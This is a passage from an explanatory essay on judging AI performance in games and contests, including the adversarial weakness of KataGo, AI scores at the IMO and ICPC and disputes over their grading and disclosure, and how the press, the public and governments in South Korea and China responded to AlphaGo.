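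- The researchers also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but a newly trained one won 81% of its games with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.
- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, did not remove the weakness.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. But the strategies that still beat it were mostly variations on the same ring, which people can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that tries the ring.

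### A rating from many games

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, has combined a short exhibition with a larger sample. In August 2025, its Game Arena held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won, and xAI's Grok 4 came second. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout with up to four games in each match, so a model could be eliminated after only four games.

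The organisers based the models' ratings on a separate set of games, with more than 40 for each pair of models, or more than 1,100 in total for the eight models. Chessdom gives the estimated human ratings as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, a gap that predicts a score of about 84% for o3. The exhibition produced a winner, but the larger sample could also show how much better that winner was. Forty games are still not many for one pairing, since a 20–20 result is consistent with winning rates from 34% to 66%, but each rating also uses the model's games against all the others.

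Kaggle planned to keep updating the chess rankings after the exhibition, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*. By early 2026, Game Arena had added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is lying. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places for Werewolf on 22 January. These rankings compare AI models with each other, so they give little direct evidence of how the models would do against people. They also put every player on one scale of strength, which would hide a weakness like KataGo's.

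### A proof that covers every opponent

Only a mathematical guarantee can rule out that some untested opponent would beat a program. Two-player games such as heads-up poker have a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, that cannot lose on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats. Libratus approximated such a strategy, so its guarantee was also only approximate. Brown and Sandholm suggest that people may have learned to beat the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs because those programs lacked such a guarantee.

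In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. To prove that one side can at least draw, they had to consider every move by the opponent but needed only one good reply to each, so they could skip most of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for the same method.

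The proof means that a program with this strategy can never lose, but it doesn't show how often the program would beat a person. In 1994, an earlier version of Schaeffer's program, Chinook, drew all six of its games against the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness.

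## Time, computing power and grading in Olympiads and programming contests

In every match discussed so far, the opponent's play affected the machine's. A mathematics olympiad or a programming contest is closer to an examination. All entrants get the same problems, and a machine can attempt them a day later on another continent without affecting the students. People therefore argue about how long the machine had, how many attempts it made at once, what tools it used, who chose the answer to submit, who marked it and when the company announced the score. They rarely complain about what the machine sees or how fast it presses a button.

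The contest that AI companies care about most is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held annually for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work individually with pen and paper. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. The answers are written proofs, each worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that even when a problem asks for a number, the marks depend on the rigour of the argument.

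### Two scores of 35

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof line by line. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others.

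A year later, at the IMO on Australia's Sunshine Coast, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Google's entry, a version of its Gemini model, read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. Its researcher Alexander Wei listed similar conditions in a thread reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025): two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 students scored higher than the two systems.

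Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, but the exam was badly suited to showing whether one was better. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who put five of that year's problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50, a level he calls "brutal". Only six students got full marks on the sixth, according to Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Any system that could solve the five easier problems but not the sixth would have scored 35, whether its limit was just above 25 or just below 50.

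### Who marked the proofs

At the IMO, the leader of each national team negotiates its students' marks with coordinators, the mathematicians responsible for marking each problem. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024, repeats a joke comparing the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors. The coordinators use confidential marking schemes and consult one another so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap in a proof.

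OpenAI arranged for three former IMO medallists to grade each proof independently, and all three had to agree on the score. Google submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators, who applied the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's score of 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects".

Some coordinators thought companies were giving such confirmations too much weight. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), who helped set and mark that year's problems, recalls employees of an AI company bringing laptops to the celebration dinner and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes similar scenes at the closing party and notes that such a check involves no marking scheme, team leader or discussion among coordinators. sragavan99 calls any claim that AI solutions had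 been "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best. Neither account names the company with the laptops. Google had confirmation from the president as well as the graders, which is considerably stronger evidence than an opinion given over dinner, but his statement doesn't describe the grading procedure.

The choice of markers probably made no difference to these two scores. Both companies published their proofs, and a reader with olympiad experience who checked problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's proof of problem 4 had a long stretch that made little progress. Anyone with enough training can confirm a complete proof. Official marking matters more for an incomplete one, because someone has to decide how many points to deduct for the gap.

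Dolinar cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies' models had used or whether people had been involved, as Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports. He also said that they could not tell whether the results were reproducible. Google's announcement ends with a note that the IMO had confirmed the answers but had not reviewed the system or the process. Official grading therefore gave Google's entry an advantage only on the correctness of the proofs, which outsiders could check for themselves for both companies.

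### The announcement

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia. Google followed on Monday. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a member of the IMO's board had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Mikhail Samin as saying that the companies cooperating with the IMO met its officials on 16 July and agreed to a stricter condition, that they would announce nothing before 28 July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Google had prepared to announce its results on the agreed date but moved the announcement forward after OpenAI's post, while the start-up Harmonic kept to the 28th. Demis Hassabis said that Google had waited for independent experts to verify the results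 and for the students to receive their acclaim, and had since received permission to publish.

OpenAI seems to have posted its announcement after the closing ceremony. A coordinator told Samin that it had posted before the ceremony, and called this "rude and inappropriate". But sragavan99, who was there and strongly disapproved of the companies' behaviour, puts the announcement within an hour after the students received their medals, which supports Brown. OpenAI also broke no agreement, since it had not made one. The IMO had written to the company two months earlier about a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on ordinary language, and Brown said that nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language. A person involved in the arrangements thought that OpenAI could have joined the others if it had asked.

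Most of the anger was on behalf of the students, who had the public's attention for less than an hour. The haste also affected the evidence, because once one company had published, its competitors had a reason to get their proofs marked that same evening. A common publication date, known to every company beforehand, would have left time for ordinary marking and removed the reward for publishing first.

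### Tao's argument: a different exam with the same students

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, responded with a thought experiment in which the students stay the same but their team leader changes the format of the exam. The left-hand column below lists his seven changes, and the right-hand column matches each with something AI developers do or could do.

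| Change to the students' exam | Counterpart in an AI entry |
|---|---|
| Several days for each question, or months inside a "time acceleration machine" | Long or massively parallel computation; Google's 2024 entry took up to three days |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | Translation into Lean, as in the same entry |
| Calculators, textbooks, proof assistants or the internet | Tools, which OpenAI and Google both said they did without in 2025 |
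| All six students work on one problem and share their progress and dead ends | "Parallel thinking", which Google's 2025 entry used |
| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is wasting time | Hints in the instructions; Google's 2025 entry had general ones |
| The leader hands in only the best of the six solutions | Generating many answers and submitting one |
| If nobody does well, the leader quietly withdraws the team | Testing a model and publishing only a good score |

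In every version the students still write the solutions. But Tao argues that a student or team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the other formats. A score is therefore weak evidence of ability unless its format is known. He added that his remarks were not aimed at any single result and that he would not comment on self-reported scores whose method the company had not disclosed before the competition.

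A calculation shows how much the choice of the best solution alone can do. Suppose that each of the six students has a one-in-three chance of solving any given problem, and ignore partial credit. A student working alone then averages 14 points out of 42. If the leader can recognise a correct solution, the team fails on a problem only when all six students do, so it solves each one with probability

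1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91

and averages about 38 points, three more than the 2025 gold threshold. No student has become any better at mathematics. The gain for a real AI system would be smaller than this, because repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems, and the system also has to tell a correct proof from a plausible one.

Something close to Tao's experiment happened that summer with an actual model. The mathematician Emily Riehl reports in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that in a parallel test by the website MathArena, none of five publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a completely correct solution. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang then used a procedure that had the same Gemini model repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, and it solved five of the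 six problems. An early version of the procedure also included hints, such as to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. The later version worked with Grok 4 and GPT-5 too, although GPT-5 came out after the exam, so its training data could have included the solutions.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but denies that they matter much, comparing them to criticisms of a talking horse's grammar. It argues that nearly any high-school student given several days, five collaborators and a few hints would still almost always score zero. It considers the format important for ranking AI models against each other, but finds it remarkable that a general-purpose language model could write these proofs at all. It also argues that running many processes at once is fair, since an AI system can do that in real use.

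That is a good answer to anyone who thought Tao was dismissing the result, which he wasn't. It doesn't justify the comparisons people made most often, between OpenAI's system and Google's and between either system and the students. Nor does it show what such a proof costs. If a company runs a thousand attempts to get one good answer, the capability is real, but few mathematicians could afford to use it.

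### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2025 IMO had no formal rules for AI entries, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. The July 2025 minutes of the informatics olympiad (IOI, 2025) record that some AI companies had been invited to compete on site without the involvement of its international committee.

The arrangements were firmer by July 2026, when the IMO met in Shanghai. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42. According to the AFP news agency's report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students' exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. Its model, dots-note-3.0, was a test version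 and the lightest of a family of three, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants, or about one in 95, had perfect scores. In 2025, five students had beaten every AI entry by getting full marks, but this time the best any student could do was tie. The students' success rate can't be compared closely with the AI results, because the IMO publishes every student's marks, including the zeros, while a company whose model did badly can choose not to disclose it. Without a public list of AI entrants, nobody can work out what share of them succeeded.

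A perfect score also can't show how far a system is above the level of the exam. AlphaGo's games without a handicap against other Go programs had the same limitation. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models and reported a perfect 42 points for each. AFP didn't report who marked the answers. If those scores are correct, the IMO no longer separates the leading models.

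Headlines about that paper did not all describe the same achievement. In its test, the coding-tool company Cline gave each model several attempts at each problem and counted the best score, which is the sixth of Tao's changes. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) puts the median student, who had one attempt, at 16 points.

The new International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) went further than the IMO in setting written rules. For 2026 it created a track for AI systems, separate from the student contest and with its own medals. IOAI's *AI Model Track* says that AI agents had to write and submit all the code without human involvement. The rules published by IOAI (2026) also required entrants to register beforehand and submit within six-hour windows. If the organisers publish the list of entrants, registration addresses Tao's last example, in which a team that does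 badly withdraws unnoticed.

### A programming final with an automatic judge

Marking causes far less trouble in programming contests because a computer does it. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours and write programs to solve problems. The judging system runs each program on hidden test cases, and the program must pass them all. A team can try again after a failure, but if it eventually solves the problem, each rejected attempt adds 20 minutes to its time. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and time only breaks ties.

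At the ICPC world final in Baku in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Google's system solved 10. The ICPC ran a supervised track for AI entries. OpenAI said its system received the problems in the same form as the students, had the same five hours and submitted its programs to the contest's judge. Google's entry ran remotely and started ten minutes after the students.

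OpenAI was also more open than it had been in July about how it chose which solutions to submit. GPT-5 and an unreleased model both wrote solutions, and the unreleased model decided which to submit. The judge accepted solutions to 11 problems on the first attempt and to the hardest problem on the ninth. A human team could also have made nine attempts. The eight failures would have added 160 penalty minutes, but the team would still have come first with 12 problems solved.

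This kind of supervision confirms when each program was submitted and whether it worked. It does not cover the programs that the system wrote and discarded before submitting, or the computing power used to produce them. The five-hour limit also did not affect both sides equally, because three students sharing one keyboard can type only one program at a time, while an AI system can work on all 12 problems from the first minute.

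### Ten hours against Psyho

In July 2025, in the same week as the IMO, a human beat an OpenAI system in the contest that most resembled a traditional match between human and machine. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, let the system compete against the finalists in its World Tour final for heuristic programming in Tokyo. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won with a score about 9.5% higher than that of the OpenAI system, which came second.

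A heuristic contest sets a single problem that nobody is expected to solve perfectly. In this one, contestants had ten hours to write and improve programs that guided robots across a grid to their destinations in as few moves as possible. That format ought to suit a machine, because a program gets a score as soon as it runs, while a mathematician has to read a proof to know whether it is right. A system can therefore generate many versions of a program and keep the best. A machine also has the advantage of stamina. Dębiak said afterwards that he was completely exhausted and had barely slept for days.

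OpenAI sponsored the event and competed in it, much as IBM had done in 1997, but it had less influence than IBM. AtCoder set the problem, the scoring was automatic, and the human finalists had qualified through earlier contests rather than being invited by the sponsor. Dębiak had previously worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its paper on OpenAI Five. These ties give little reason for suspicion, particularly since OpenAI lost. The use of a single problem for the whole final is a greater weakness in the evidence, because OpenAI might have beaten Dębiak on a different one.

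### What an announcement has to disclose

These disputes suggest a list of things a reader needs to know to interpret a score. The table applies this list to the two IMO announcements of July 2025, which reported the same score.

| What to disclose | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Method, before the contest | No | No |
| Time allowed | Two sessions of 4½ hours | Within the 4½-hour limit |
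| Form of the problems | Official text | Official text |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
| Hints and instructions | Not published | General hints and past solutions supplied; exact wording not published |
| Computing power | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts per problem | Not given | Several solutions explored in parallel; number not given |
| How the system chose its answer | Not given | It could combine solutions before answering; no further detail |
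| Marking | Three former medallists, arranged by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
| Answers published | Yes | Yes |
| Outside check on how the system produced them | None | None |

The two announcements leave out nearly the same things. Both establish that an AI system produced five correct proofs, if the companies' accounts of human involvement are true, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Neither shows which system was better or what a solution cost. Google volunteered that its system had been given hints, and OpenAI didn't say whether its own instructions contained any, so the hints are weak grounds for ranking Google lower. OpenAI said that its model was not specific to the IMO, but Wei said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the final push for that year's contest had lasted a couple of months.

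The number of attempts and the computing power used would be the most useful additions. Companies already have both figures but may be least willing to publish them, since they reveal costs and methods to competitors.

The First Proof project has tested how many developers will accept stricter terms. Mathematicians set its problems, which are closer to research than to an olympiad. In a pilot round in February 2026, companies' undisclosed internal efforts did far better than their public models. The organisers tightened the rules for the second round in June, and according to Scientific American, only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six of the ten problems. That score is already out of date, because AI systems have since settled much harder open problems.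 The small number of entrants is a more lasting problem, because an organiser who demands full disclosure may end up with a well-run contest that most of the leading companies decline to enter.

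## What the press, the public and governments concluded

A company has little need to accept a contest with strict disclosure rules, because a win brings publicity even when outsiders know little about how it was achieved. Publicity shows only that people heard about a match, not that journalists explained it well or that readers believed them. Attention is fairly easy to document, but very few surveys measured what people believed. Claims about how governments reacted depend heavily on dates.

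### Publicity and audiences

Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM estimated the 1996 match against Kasparov earned it more than $250 million in "free favorable advertising", and the rematch $500 million in free publicity. The rematch figure is more than 450 times the prize fund.

IBM had reason to prefer a high number, and Schaeffer and Plaat don't say how it reached either figure. Companies often make such estimates by pricing news coverage at what the same space or airtime would have cost as advertising. That method would count reports of Kasparov's cheating allegations, which dominated the coverage after game 3, at full value. It also doesn't measure what readers concluded from an article or whether they finished it.

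IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after game 2 and later by more than $10, to a record high. Investors, unlike publicists, were risking money on their opinion, but they may have been reacting to other IBM news or a rising market.

The counts of journalists and spectators are more reliable. IBM prepared a press room for 90 journalists and eventually accredited more than 300. Five of the six games sold out in an auditorium with up to 500 seats, most priced at $25. Schaeffer and Plaat also noticed that the media treated Kasparov's win in game 1 rather casually but covered Deep Blue's win in game 2 very heavily. If that pattern is typical, someone who follows AI through the headlines will hear about more of its wins than its losses.

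The audience figures for AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol again come from the organiser. Google wrote on its Korean blog that tens of millions of people in China watched the games live, and that a hashtag about the match had 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. One person can account for many page views, so the second figure is not a count of people. Searches for the rules of Go rose sharply in the United States and sales of Go boards jumped in South Korea, but these are signs of interest in Go and may have had little to do with AI.

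### From a last stand to a partnership

Much of the press treated the 1997 match as a test of human superiority. *Newsweek*'s cover line was "The Brain's Last Stand", and other articles predicted that a win for Deep Blue would hurt humanity's self-image as much as Galileo and Darwin had. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that journalists had played on their readers' fear of the unknown. They thought better of the talk-show hosts David Letterman and Jay Leno, who joked that the machine could not go on a date or jump a fence.

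Journalists who treated chess as a measure of intelligence were adopting an existing idea. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces it through the history of AI. Since the 1960s, AI researchers had called chess their "drosophila", after the fruit fly that geneticists use as a simple model for studying heredity. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Employers made the same assumption about people. Early advertisements for programmers asked for skill at chess, and one of IBM's first programmers was a US Open chess champion.

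Researchers also learned early that they could win a public argument with a match. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play a newer program, MacHack, and he lost badly. A computing society gloated in its bulletin that "the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus had never claimed to be a strong player, and the result had no bearing on his criticism of AI. Researchers kept using it to deflect critics anyway.

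Ensmenger explains why a chess result could make news as a statement about the human mind, and describes how the excitement faded once people considered how Deep Blue played: "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared". Because this history is built from documents, it can't show how common each interpretation was.

Companies presented their matches differently in 2016 than in 1997, according to Bory's *Deep new* (2019), which draws on newspapers, magazines, books, documentaries and the live broadcasts. In 1997, IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue's match as a fight between humankind and an obscure, humanlike player made of hardware. In 2016, DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent software that did not play like a human and that people could cooperate with. Bory argues that companies use such stories to promote what is new about their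 products, and that talk of beauty and trust may make people readier to accept AI in their daily lives.

The contrast between conflict and cooperation fits what the two companies wanted the public to think, but newspapers were less consistent. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that Deep Blue "played like a human" (quoted in Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning*, 2018), but an editorial the day after the Seoul match, Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock*, held that the public had noticed above all AlphaGo's ability to play "just as humans do". In South Korea the tone was often far from cooperative. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and quotes a Korean newspaper's Go correspondent, who said that "many people drank alcohol" on the evening after one of Lee's defeats.

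The word "transparent" also describes DeepMind's conduct better than it describes AlphaGo. The company had published its method before the match, whereas IBM withheld its logs. But when AlphaGo collapsed in game 4, its developers could not immediately explain why.

The players may also account for part of the change. Lee mostly blamed himself, but Kasparov accused his opponents of cheating, which gave reporters in 1997 a quarrel to write about, whatever IBM's publicists wanted. Coverage also varied by country, with Chinese newspapers more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. With so many differences between the two events, it is hard to tell how much of the change in coverage DeepMind caused.

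### Looking for the matches in 30 years of news

If the matches changed how much the press wrote about AI, the change should appear in a long series of articles. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) uses more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016. Fast and Horvitz picked out more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

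The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, when the field went through a slump, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009.

| Match | Where it falls in the series |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997 | Just after the low point, and 12 years or more before the steep rise |
| Watson, February 2011 | More than a year after the steep rise began |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Two months before the series ends |

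None of these matches could have started the steep rise. Fast and Horvitz don't know its cause, but note that it followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California. Watson may have helped to keep the rise going. The data end too soon to show whether AlphaGo did. Other studies of news coverage find a large increase starting between 2014 and 2016, but they can't easily separate AlphaGo's effect from that of other AI developments at the time.

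Deep Blue did affect what articles about AI discussed. "Chess" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI in 1995–1999, along with "Mars" and "Hubble telescope", though a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify. The method probably missed some of the coverage, since an article that described Deep Blue only as a "computer" would not have counted. A match would also be likely to produce a burst of interest lasting a few weeks, which would not show up in yearly totals.

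Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, which gives little support to the idea that matches frightened the press. The share of AI articles mentioning fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level, but the whole collection contains only 231 such mentions. Game results can also influence later coverage, as in a hopeful 2013 article that introduced a medical diagnosis project by recalling that Watson had beaten the best *Jeopardy!* champions.

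### Surveys

Measuring a match's effect on public belief would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after it. With 1,000 people in each poll, a change of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance. Apparently nobody ran such polls for Deep Blue, Watson or AlphaGo, even in South Korea, where the results would have been most interesting.

On 28 January 2016, just after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the British polling company YouGov (2016) asked 4,389 adults whether computers would become as intelligent as humans within 100 years. No answer got more than 28%. On 18 March, three days after Lee's last game against AlphaGo, YouGov asked 5,018 adults whether the future of AI made them more excited or afraid. The three answers got 31%, 32% and 37%, so neither excitement nor fear had a majority.

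Because the questions differ, the polls can't show whether anyone changed their mind between January and March. In both polls, the pollsters also began by telling people about AlphaGo's victory, so the answers may not reflect how people felt when they hadn't just been reminded of it.

Another British survey, published in the week the Seoul match ended, found that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity (Conn, 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Fears*). Without an earlier survey for comparison, these figures don't show whether the fears were a reaction to AlphaGo.

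The evidence of what the South Korean public believed comes mainly from people who wrote about the public. In its editorial *Reality check*, The Korea Herald claimed that AlphaGo's win had made many Koreans afraid that AI would soon replace people in intellectual jobs, but considered these fears overblown. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the match with spreading terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution" to ordinary people. Maeng (2018), in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, studied the rhetoric of people who used such terms. These accounts agree, so the match was probably widely discussed and probably worried many people, but they can't show how many people worried or for how long.

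*신문기사에 나타난 인공지능 담론에 대한 주제범주 분석* (2017) covers 525 articles about AI published between January 2016 and June 2017 in two Korean national dailies, the Chosun Ilbo and the Hankyoreh. The match was one of the study's seven main subjects, which also included AI research, companies and uses. The hardest issues included job losses, harm from errors and misuse, and how schools should prepare people. The discussion had evidently moved well beyond the board game that began it, though the study has no earlier period for comparison.

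### Assuming that one ability implies others

A person who sees a machine win at Go has to guess what else it can do, and experiments can test that guess more directly than polls can. In people, success at one mental task is often a sign of ability at others, which is presumably why those early employers wanted chess players. The same guess about a machine may be badly wrong, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

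*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) compared how people judge themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants tended to overestimate how well the AI would do relative to themselves. They also strongly expected an agent that was good at one kind of task to be good at the rest, even after seeing evidence against this. They never fully learned which tasks suited which agent.

This kind of guess can do practical harm. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people predict a language model's performance on other questions after seeing it answer one. Their predictions follow regular patterns, but the models don't always behave as predicted. Someone who sees a strong model answer a difficult question correctly may trust it with an easier one, which it then gets wrong. A weaker model would have failed the first question, and the person would have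 done the second task without it. So when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks that people choose to give it.

Neither experiment involved a public match, and watching a champion lose on television may affect people differently from seeing a few test answers. But the experiments make it plausible that spectators who see an AI win at one game immediately conclude that AI in general has advanced, as Canaan and colleagues found journalists and researchers doing. The experiments also suggest that later failures might not change that impression. The joke that Deep Blue couldn't jump over a fence relied on an obvious limitation, but few people would have known which intellectual tasks the machine couldn't do.

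### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul, the South Korean government said it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI by 2020. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes a "hastily-arranged" meeting at which President Park Geun-hye called AlphaGo a wake-up call. Six large companies, including Samsung, Hyundai and Naver, agreed to join a new research centre. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* also presents South Korea's AI strategy as a response to public attention after the match.

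The timing and the president's words are strong evidence that the match influenced the announcement. But officials could hardly have drawn up a five-year strategy and recruited six companies in the eight days since game 1, and there are signs that they had started earlier. The science ministry had been promoting AI for years. In 2013 it announced that a computer would be South Korea's quiz champion in 2017, a goal that seems like a response to Watson.

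China News Service's *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* (2016) reported on 14 March that the ministry had created a five-person AI team because of AlphaGo's three straight wins. But it also said the team had started work the week before. AlphaGo's third win came on Saturday 12 March, so that win can't have been the reason. The report added that a large AI plan was expected the following month. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported on 15 March that the ministry had decided to "speed up" its work, and that a research institute was expected in the first half of the year.

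Most of the money was not new either. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, an analysis from the government's institute for science and technology planning, 이동욱 (2016) projected existing programmes to 2020.

| | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Government spending on AI and related research, 2016 | 135.2 |
| Projected spending on the same programmes, 2016–2020 | 744.1 |
| Announced total to 2020 | 1,000 |
| Room for additional spending | About 260 |

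About three quarters of the trillion won would therefore have been spent anyway under existing plans. An increase of 260 billion won is still substantial, but the government defined the field broadly. In 2016, brain research received 47.6 billion won, and machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion, or about 2% of the total. Experts whom 이동욱 surveyed ranked machine learning the most important of the core technologies. He also reported that ministries and companies were competing hard for the new funds, and that some were relabelling existing projects as AI.

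The World Economic Forum also influenced policy that spring. It had made the "fourth industrial revolution" the main theme of its Davos meeting in January, and Korean officials took up the phrase. The government published its long-term plan on 27 December 2016 and presented it in the title as a response to the fourth industrial revolution.

The match probably brought the strategy forward by a few weeks and made the announcement more ambitious. It may have mattered more in the following months, because the strategic council that Park announced on 17 March met in August and chose AI as one of five national growth projects, with a budget of 768 billion won. The research institute opened in October, several months later than ETNews had expected. When the South Korean government published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the next year's budget alone set aside 1.7 trillion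 won, though this covered data and networks as well as AI. By then AI had been progressing rapidly elsewhere for more than three years, so the match probably explains little of the increase.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

The investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space in 1957. According to the Computer History Museum's summary of his argument, this one victory led China to spend billions of dollars on AI research to catch up with the United States. People who make this argument usually have in mind the national AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017, which aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030.

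Other accounts of China's rise in AI begin with a different match. Martin (2019), a study of how American news covers Chinese AI, opens with Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017. That match makes a better story because Ke was Chinese and lost in China, but it took place only about two months before the plan, which is hardly enough time for a government to write a national strategy involving many ministries. If a match prompted the plan, it was much more likely the one in Seoul, 16 months before the plan.

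A timeline from SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, makes even that less certain. The table shows this timeline with the matches, South Korea's March announcement and China's 2017 plan added.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol; South Korea announces its AI strategy |
| April 2016 | Japan launches a council on AI strategy |
| May 2016 | China issues a three-year action plan for AI |
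| October 2016 | The United States publishes a report on the future of AI and a national research plan |
| December 2016 | The United States publishes a report on AI and the economy; South Korea issues its long-term plan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China issues its national AI plan |

China already had an AI plan two months after Lee's defeat, as part of a wider programme called "Internet Plus", and officials had probably begun work on it before the match. The American plans of October 2016 are another possible explanation, besides the match, for what China did next, because a government competing with the United States has an obvious reason to respond to an American strategy. Japan and the United States also produced plans that year, though neither had seen its champion lose to AlphaGo. All these governments could see the same progress in machine learning, of which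 the match was one very public example.

The Chinese coverage also fits the theory poorly, because the press tended to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, which doesn't suggest a country in shock. But people could admire the program and still worry that an American company owned it, and officials may have seen the match differently from newspapers.

Lee knows the Chinese industry well, but as an investor in it he also benefits from the story of a nation racing to catch up. American readers have their own reasons to find the comparison with Sputnik persuasive. Martin argues that news about China's AI ambitions relies on and reinforces the idea of China as a threat, and the comparison fits that idea well.

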